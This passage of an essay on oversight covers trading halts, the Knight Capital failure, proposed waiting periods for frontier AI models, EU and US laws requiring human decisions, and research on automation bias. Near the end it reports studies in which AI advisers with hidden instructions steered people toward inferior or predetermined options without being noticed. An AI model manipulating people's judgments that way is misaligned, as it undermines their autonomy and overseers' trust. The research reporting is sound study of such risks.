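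These pauses are timed, so trading resumes by default, without an official having to decide that it is safe. A default like that removed the protection at the benefits agency, but in a market thousands of investors have a reason to use the 15 minutes, and the auction combines their separate decisions into a price.

Other halts end only when someone decides to lift them. When a company is about to publish important news, its exchange can suspend trading in the shares, and exchange staff decide when investors have had time to absorb the news. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days if it doubts what the company has told investors. If the share trades outside an exchange, a broker must usually file current information about the company and have it reviewed before quoting a price again, even after the suspension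 ends.

### Selling before the halt

Investors know where the thresholds are, so they can sell before a halt begins. This is the safe course for somebody who has borrowed money to buy shares, because they cannot sell during the halt, however bad the news becomes. If many people do this, their selling pushes the price towards the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with optimistic and pessimistic investors. The optimists normally borrow to hold more shares. As the price nears the threshold that triggers a trading halt, they cut their holdings because they won't be able to adjust them during the halt, and the pessimists increasingly set the price. Compared with a market that never halts, prices are lower and swing more from moment to moment, although the daily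 range is narrower. The rule also raises the chance of reaching the threshold, and this effect grows as the price gets closer to it.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like an extreme case. Its new rule halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the market hit both thresholds, the second within minutes of reopening. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the trading day lasted less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the episode cannot show how much of the decline the rule caused. But with only two percentage points between the thresholds, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly.

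The American thresholds are further apart. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market hit the 7% threshold on four days and never reached 13%, although it closed 12% down on one of them. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts appeared to have calmed trading without doing harm. These firms help to run the system they were judging, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved on those days without halts. Still, the two countries' experience suggests that the gap between thresholds matters a good deal.

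Pausing one security while related ones keep trading causes a different problem. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused individual securities nearly 1,300 times, mostly funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with its holdings by buying one and selling the other. They could not do this reliably when either might be paused, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

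### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A market's own stops respond to prices, so they can miss a firm that is sending orders by mistake. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million through such orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes the incident.

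Knight's router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. To join a new trading programme, Knight wrote new code for the router's eight servers and reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. A technician missed one server when installing the code, so the flag still started Power Peg there. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, and in 2005 had moved the counter that tracked whether an order was complete. Without the counter, the eighth server kept sending smaller orders to market after the customers' orders had been filled.

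SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

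Senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in one account soon after the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight relied on people to watch the process as it ran, without an automatic hold to help them, and they could not quickly tell where the position came from.

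It also had no procedure for halting SMARS or for telling technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. The order does not explain why nobody disconnected it anyway. Technicians may have hesitated to do so without clear authority because SMARS also carried genuine orders, about 1% of all trading in listed US shares. They tried to repair the router while it was trading. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those as well. The same wrong guess would have cost almost nothing if the router had been stopped first.

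A 2010 rule requires brokers such as Knight to have automatic controls that check orders before they reach the market. The controls must block orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold, are clearly wrong in price or size, or look like duplicates. The SEC found that Knight's order router, SMARS, lacked adequate controls of this kind, such as a comparison of the orders leaving it with those entering it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a working $2 million stop would have tripped almost immediately. The account also held ordinary positions for short periods, so Knight might have needed a higher limit to avoid false stops, but even a $200 million limit would have tripped in under a minute and a half.

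One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down some strategies when losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build one. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote real prices. It fixed that system without asking whether other systems needed similar controls. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the 2010 rule (SEC, 2013).

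### A waiting period for new AI models

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If models eventually design and train their successors without anyone understanding the work, an undetected flaw in one could pass to the next, much as the agency's mistaken debts were fed into the next month's run.

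*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed legislation to slow AI development. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the most advanced models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve future ones.

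The wait is a timed pause, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Training that the government has blocked, by contrast, stays blocked until officials decide otherwise. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports the power to block training but expects disputes over the judgements involved, since nobody can yet measure these risks well.

A wait would give testers time to look for dangerous behaviour before the model shapes its successor, and engineers time to improve monitoring and security. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published earlier in November, sets out a detailed design. The company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model version, and for a set number of days afterwards its staff could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could use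 the fingerprint to confirm that the company deploys the version it tested, a check that Knight did not make on its eighth server.

In this design the company may continue training during the wait, partly because a ban would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a model already causing damage, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. The wait might start at 10 days and grow to 90, because some problems appear only when many copies of a model work together or when a single copy works on a task for a long time.

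Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. Safety and security staff may still use the new model during the wait (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

### Too short, or too convenient for the leaders

Some critics think the wait would achieve very little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a loss of control. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, and only if no progress occurred during them. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do.

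Progress would continue during a waiting period, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They contrast this with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that first called for a slowdown and hoped to gain an extra year or two. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two analyses are not independent, because both use a model built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. The model's results are very uncertain.

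A pause can also provide more than delay. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to Lifland's modelling. Yet The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work, and that it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei has said the postponement will last longer if progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January, so when it ends depends on Anthropic's own judgement as well as the date.

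David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, objects that the plan would protect the companies proposing it. He calls it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a small firm with many custom models cannot. In September, Sacks had argued for relying on product liability instead of an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

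The charge has some force against compulsory testing, depending on who has to pay for it. But Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and a waiting period would not burden a firm without a frontier model. A newcomer that did catch up might find 90 idle days harder to withstand than Anthropic would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability should remain but cannot ensure safety alone. Compensation is of little use if no company could pay for the harm.

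In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all, when Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. Karpf wrote before Anthropic's waiting period existed, but the question applies to it. The period is less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei recommends for everyone, and Anthropic can shorten or drop it. An outside agency would have less to gain from an early restart.

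Competition with China is an argument against stopping. Parekh contrasts Amodei's plan with one from OpenAI that names no enforcer, but even an American enforcer could not bind Chinese companies. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If China did not slow down, a four-month delay could use up a third to two thirds of that lead. Amodei accepts losing some of the lead but opposes a general pause. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, more time than any American lead could provide, and therefore wants to pause and negotiate an international agreement.

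### What makes a stop useful

An automatic stop helps only if halting is safer than continuing, and it is most useful before a step that nobody can reverse. At Knight, halting was clearly safer, because a stopped router would have left customers waiting but added nothing to the loss. On Air France 447, the autopilot's disconnection left a confused crew to fly the aircraft, and a Waymo taxi that stopped for advice could block an ambulance. A designer can sometimes make a stop safer by halting less of the system. The wait for AI models leaves existing products running and stops only one use of the newest model, so patients and businesses keep what they already have, though improvements may reach them a few months later.

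The pause also has to be long enough for people to learn something that could change the decision to restart. Fifteen minutes may be enough for investors to find out whether a rumour is true, but it is far too short for the benefits agency. If its caseworker can carefully check 50 files a day, testing the repaired software on 200 cases takes four working days. A stop that ended automatically after one day would restart deductions before anyone knew whether the repair had worked. Nobody has shown that 60 or 90 days is enough to find a subtle flaw in an advanced AI model. Under Amodei's proposal, if tests were unfinished on the last day, the company could deploy the model unless the agency had extended the wait.

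## Laws that require a person to decide or to review

A company can remove its own approval step when it becomes inconvenient, but it cannot lawfully remove one that legislation requires. Laws involve people in automated decisions in three ways. Some forbid software from making certain decisions, so a person must make them. Others require only that a person be able to monitor the software and overrule it. A third group lets the software decide but gives the affected person a right to have someone review the decision.

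| Legal design | Who or what brings the person in | When | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required decision | The law, for every decision of a certain kind | Before the decision takes effect | Weigh the case and reach a different result |
| Oversight | The overseer, who chooses when to step in | At any time while the system runs | Understand the output, reverse it and stop the system |
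| Review on request | The affected person, by asking | Usually after the decision takes effect | Hear the objection and change the result |

At the benefits agency, the approval gate for large recoveries is a required decision, and the optional "cancel recovery" button is a form of oversight. If the agency reviewed debts only on request, the warehouse worker would have to realise that her £1,200 debt was wrong and complain. She would lose money while she waited unless her complaint suspended the deductions.

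### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on somebody. One of the GDPR's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under these exceptions, a human does not have to make the decision, but the person affected can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

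In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it. The wording had left some doubt, because it gives people a "right" not to be subject to these decisions, which could have meant that an organisation may automate them until somebody objects.

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. When OQ asked for the data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

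The CJEU ruled that the score itself was the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the score played a "determining role". The CJEU was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

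The law therefore treats the decision as already made by the time a bank clerk receives the score and types the refusal. SCHUFA may still produce such scores if one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the German court must check whether German law contains a valid exception. In February 2025, the CJEU held in another case that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

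In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this would abandon the general ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among national governments seemed to have dropped the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but they must still negotiate with the European Parliament. Until a new law passes, Article 22 applies as the CJEU interpreted it.

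### When a signature counts as a decision

Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes alone, so an organisation can try to avoid it by adding a person who signs off on them. If this works for the benefits agency, a worthless approval step can leave the warehouse worker worse off than having none, because she loses her right under Article 22 to demand human intervention and the agency no longer has to give her the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions.

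Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Amsterdam's court of appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement had been little more than symbolic.

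In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations across Europe. The case began with a complaint to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings.

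Uber plans to appeal. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes the company as saying its policies include human reviews. Uber denies ever having automated a permanent deactivation, so the two sides disagree about the facts. It also considers the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, while the case covers 2018 to 2022 and includes the suspensions for suspected fraud.

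A regulator could start by checking how long reviewers spend on each case. If a caseworker signs 400 recoveries in an eight-hour day, each gets 72 seconds, though a proper review takes five minutes. In the SCHUFA case, banks' near-automatic refusals counted as evidence that the score decided the outcome. But a high rate of agreement, like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, does not by itself prove that reviewers were careless. A regulator could learn more by planting cases with known errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

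### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on oversight. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, and decisions to grant or reclaim public benefits. Companies must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system safely. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

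These requirements do not generally oblige anyone to review a particular file. A benefits agency might satisfy Article 14 with a well-trained supervisor who could cancel any of 1,000 recoveries but looks at only ten. The Act can accommodate this because it requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

Article 14 also requires that the system be provided in a form that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. This requirement is modest, since a company could argue that a warning in the manual meets it. A design that made caseworkers record their own view before seeing the software's answer would do more to secure an independent judgment. Ben Green, in a survey of oversight policies, questions whether people can perform the role such rules give them.

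The rule is much stricter for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a true re-entry constraint, and the default is no action.

The value of having two people check a match depends on whether they make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirmed 10 out of 100 false matches and their mistakes were independent, only one false match in 100 would get past both. But if the 10 that the first reviewer confirms are people who closely resemble somebody on the watchlist, the second reviewer will probably confirm most of them too. EU or national law can also waive the check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these are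 some of the main uses of the technology.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. For AI covered by product safety law, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. The Commission wanted to link the start to the publication of technical standards, but Parliament insisted on fixed dates, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

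A listed system that reaches the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if somebody substantially modifies it later, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. A lender that buys scoring software in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged might never have to meet Article 14, so companies have a reason to buy early.

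The Act also covers only AI, so it probably doesn't apply to software that uses a fixed formula written by people, as the benefits agency's software may. Article 22 covers automated processing of every kind.

### Couriers and drivers managed by apps

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, uses all three designs for people who work through apps, including the self-employed. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and these staff must have the authority to override them. The directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing this job, since employees who fear for their positions have a reason to agree with the software.

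Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review of any decision that an automated system makes or supports, including one about pay. The platform must give a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

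An app may therefore refuse to pay a courier for one delivery and have the refusal reviewed later, but only a person may decide to close the courier's account. This distinction matches the size of the harm fairly well, since a courier can usually wait two weeks for a small payment but not for their whole income. However, it also means the platform needs somebody on duty who can suspend a driver if a passenger reports an assault at 2 a.m. The directive does not specify how much of the file that person must read, so a platform could still try to comply by having them click to approve a decision after barely looking at it.

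EU states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported for EUobserver in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. Haász (2026) identified them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in a Hungarian report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

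The delay matters because a directive normally binds governments, not private companies, so a driver in Germany cannot sue a platform simply for breaking a rule Germany has not yet adopted. Article 22 already protects that driver against fully automated deactivation, as the Uber case shows, but the driver must wait for some of the directive's additions, such as the two-week limit for a reply.

### Britain and the United States

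Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026 and let organisations automate most decisions that significantly affect people, without involving a human beforehand. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention afterwards. A restriction closer to the old one remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

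Under the new rules, a British benefits agency could use wage records to create a debt automatically if it notified the claimant and gave her someone to complain to. It would need a stronger legal basis to cut her disability benefit automatically using her medical records.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so a person merely signing it off should not be enough. In judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a future government could make the test easier or harder to pass without a new Act.

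The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some laws require a clinician's decision before an insurer refuses treatment. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A federal rule requires a similar expert review in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose over the government's own insurance. State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and those employers cover most Americans who have insurance through work.

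California requires a doctor's decision only for denials, so software may still approve treatment without a doctor. This makes sense if a wrong denial can harm a patient while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. But a law that requires only a doctor's decision may not prevent a doctor from signing denials in bulk, as some insurance doctors have done. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

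California's privacy agency has written a more precise test for businesses that automate decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. Its rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it, although some hiring and admissions decisions have separate exceptions. The agency gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply.

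The opt-out brings in a person before the decision, but people have to choose it without knowing whether the software would treat them badly. They can appeal once they know the result, but by then they may have lost the flat or the job.

### How few people appeal

American health insurance has some of the best figures on appeals, though they cover all denials, not only automated ones. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones they reconsidered. People with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and insurers reversed 44% of the appealed denials.

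The 81.7% does not mean that four in five denials were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some win by sending documents that the insurer had not seen. But so few denials are appealed that many errors could remain. Out of every 100 Medicare Advantage denials, about 12 were appealed and just under 10 were reversed. If even 11% of the other 88 were wrong, insurers left more wrongful denials in place than they corrected.

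App workers may have stronger reasons to complain, since losing an account can end their income. Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures rely on workers' own accounts and do not show how many appealed, but they suggest that many people temporarily lose work over accusations that are not upheld.

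Suppose the benefits agency replaced its approval gate with review on request. The software still gets 30 of 1,000 large recoveries wrong. If 12% of those 30 claimants ask for a review, and a thorough review corrects 80% of errors, the agency fixes about three. Under the approval gate, caseworkers caught ten, even though they missed most errors. Review on request would correct as many only if about 42% of the wrongly charged claimants asked for it.

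Review on request is much cheaper, though. If 50 claimants with genuine debts also ask, the agency carries out about 54 reviews at £40 each, for roughly £2,100, compared with £12,000 for the gate's reviews and wrongful blocks. The agency could afford to offer reviews for small debts that do not justify a gate, or for large ones that passed through it.

The review will work better if a request automatically suspends the deductions. The agency also has to tell the claimant how it calculated the debt, or she may assume that the figure is right and pay. Complaints will still miss some errors, because few people report a mistake in their own favour, and a job applicant whom software filters out may never learn why.

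An agency can also use the few complaints it receives to find similar cases. When a caseworker cancels the warehouse worker's debt, the agency could search for every other recovery based on a lump sum of wages between months with none, and put them all on hold. One successful complaint would then lead to human review for claimants who never asked for it.

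## How well people decide once they are brought back

Rules that require human involvement usually assume that the person will notice when the software is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares that assumption with research on how people work with software. It surveys 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the software's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, which in practice means that reviewers can disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

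Green concludes that people cannot reliably oversee automated decisions. Reviewers who are free to disagree with the software often do so in the wrong cases. In some experiments, explanations of the software's reasoning led people to trust its wrong answers more. Training reduces people's tendency to rely on the software but does not eliminate it. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were.

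Part of the difficulty is that agencies such as welfare offices adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging somebody else's prediction can be harder than making one. Bainbridge described the same irony in control rooms, where operators must supervise a machine that outperforms them.

The capability argument depends on the person deciding better, so Green's findings count against many required human decisions. The findings do not support full automation, which Green also rejects. Some of the evidence comes from laypeople in simulated tasks, and all of it predates today's AI agents.

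### Whether a pair beats the better of the two

Several hundred experiments have compared people working alone with people helped by AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision, as a caseworker does at an approval gate.

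The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the review used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI, drawing on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review.

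| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both reviews, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2026 result makes it less likely that this problem is fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the first review found no overall loss or gain in its studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have meant that things were improving.

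The newer estimate has its own weaknesses. The −0.35 rests on only the 171 of its 1,955 comparisons that include a test of the AI alone, and these may be unusual. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

The averages also conceal a large difference between two kinds of task. In the 2024 review, when people were better than the AI on their own, the pair beat both, with a *g* of +0.46. When the AI was better on its own, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers produced both results with the same screen layout and the same pool of participants:

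| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Somebody who knows birds will recognise a bad suggestion, but a person who detects fake reviews only slightly better than chance has no good way to decide which of the AI's answers to reject.

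This supports the capability argument and gives organisations a test to run. Before the benefits agency requires a caseworker's decision, it could measure how well the software alone, the caseworkers alone and the two together perform on the same past cases. Most researchers in the 2026 review did not do this, and agencies probably do it even less often. The results would still be averages, though, so a trivial mistake would count the same as a ruinous one.

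### Following a wrong answer

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. A caseworker might approve a debt even though payslips in the file contradict it, or overlook a suspicious debt because the software did not flag it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The more experienced radiologists did better, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

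Automated tools can also hinder skilled people. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used an automated detection tool. Six is a small group, but the result suggests that a tool can distract people who would have looked carefully without it.

In another study that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites, people made the opposite mistake and gave too little weight to correct AI advice. Reviewers therefore have trouble telling which answers to trust, and a warning to be more sceptical would make them reject good advice as well as bad.

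Improving the AI can make human review worse. Recruiters given high-quality AI recommendations read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect AI, who had a reason to keep reading.

Reviewers also can't rely on noticing when an adviser is misleading them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues with 233 participants. Participants faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work, and rated four options before and after consulting an AI. Some of the AIs had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. This made the odds of a participant preferring such an option five to eight times higher, yet at least three quarters of participants called these advisers helpful. The participants were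 members of the public choosing for themselves, so trained reviewers might do better.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

All of those experiments had a better and a worse answer, but many decisions that organisations leave to experts have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make these decisions themselves when an agent does the work. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, which reports a randomised trial of that assumption.

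They recruited 50 analysts who specialise in working out causes from data. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative that ran an advisory programme for its members. The analyst had to estimate how much the programme helped, then recommend expanding it or ending it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical decisions along the way, each with two defensible options:

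- whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms' results directly, after adjusting for other differences, or to compare how much their results changed
- whether to assess the whole membership or only the farms that enrolled
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each of these decisions and in the recommendation itself, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's German report on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

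The analysts chose the option their agent favoured in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more popular among analysts when their agent argued for it than when it argued against it.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and statistically uncertain. If the agent's side had made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. Each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so the trial had far less data on this question and could easily have missed a modest effect.

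The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the sides the coin flips had assigned in the four analytical decisions alone, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. But it makes sense that someone who has accepted a measure, a method and a set of farms will usually accept the conclusion they produce. A manager who reviewed only the recommendation would see a consistent argument and no sign of the coin flips.

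The analysts' own accounts did not reveal the influence either. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so forgetting does not explain this. The Transmitter describes a similar result from long before AI agents. A manipulated asking price swayed experienced estate agents' house valuations as much as students', but the students admitted its influence while the estate agents mostly denied it.

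KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent argued for its side before the analyst had taken one. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the agent opposed a view the analyst already held, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

These results don't show that the analysts chose badly, because both options were always defensible, and someone with no strong view may reasonably accept a competent colleague's suggestion. The trial also used one task in an unfamiliar field, nearly a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less, and the hidden instructions made the agent argue for one side. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started.

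However, an agent without such instructions also favored particular options, choosing the same five in 91% of test runs. Normally, if two analysts make different choices and reach different conclusions, their employer learns that the conclusion depends on those choices. If both analysts use the same agent and follow it as often as these analysts did, they will probably agree, and their employer may mistake that agreement for confirmation.

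The trial therefore raises a different problem for the capability argument from the one Green describes. An expert may be able to make a good decision yet add little, because they sign a decision that the machine has mostly made.

### Michigan and Cigna

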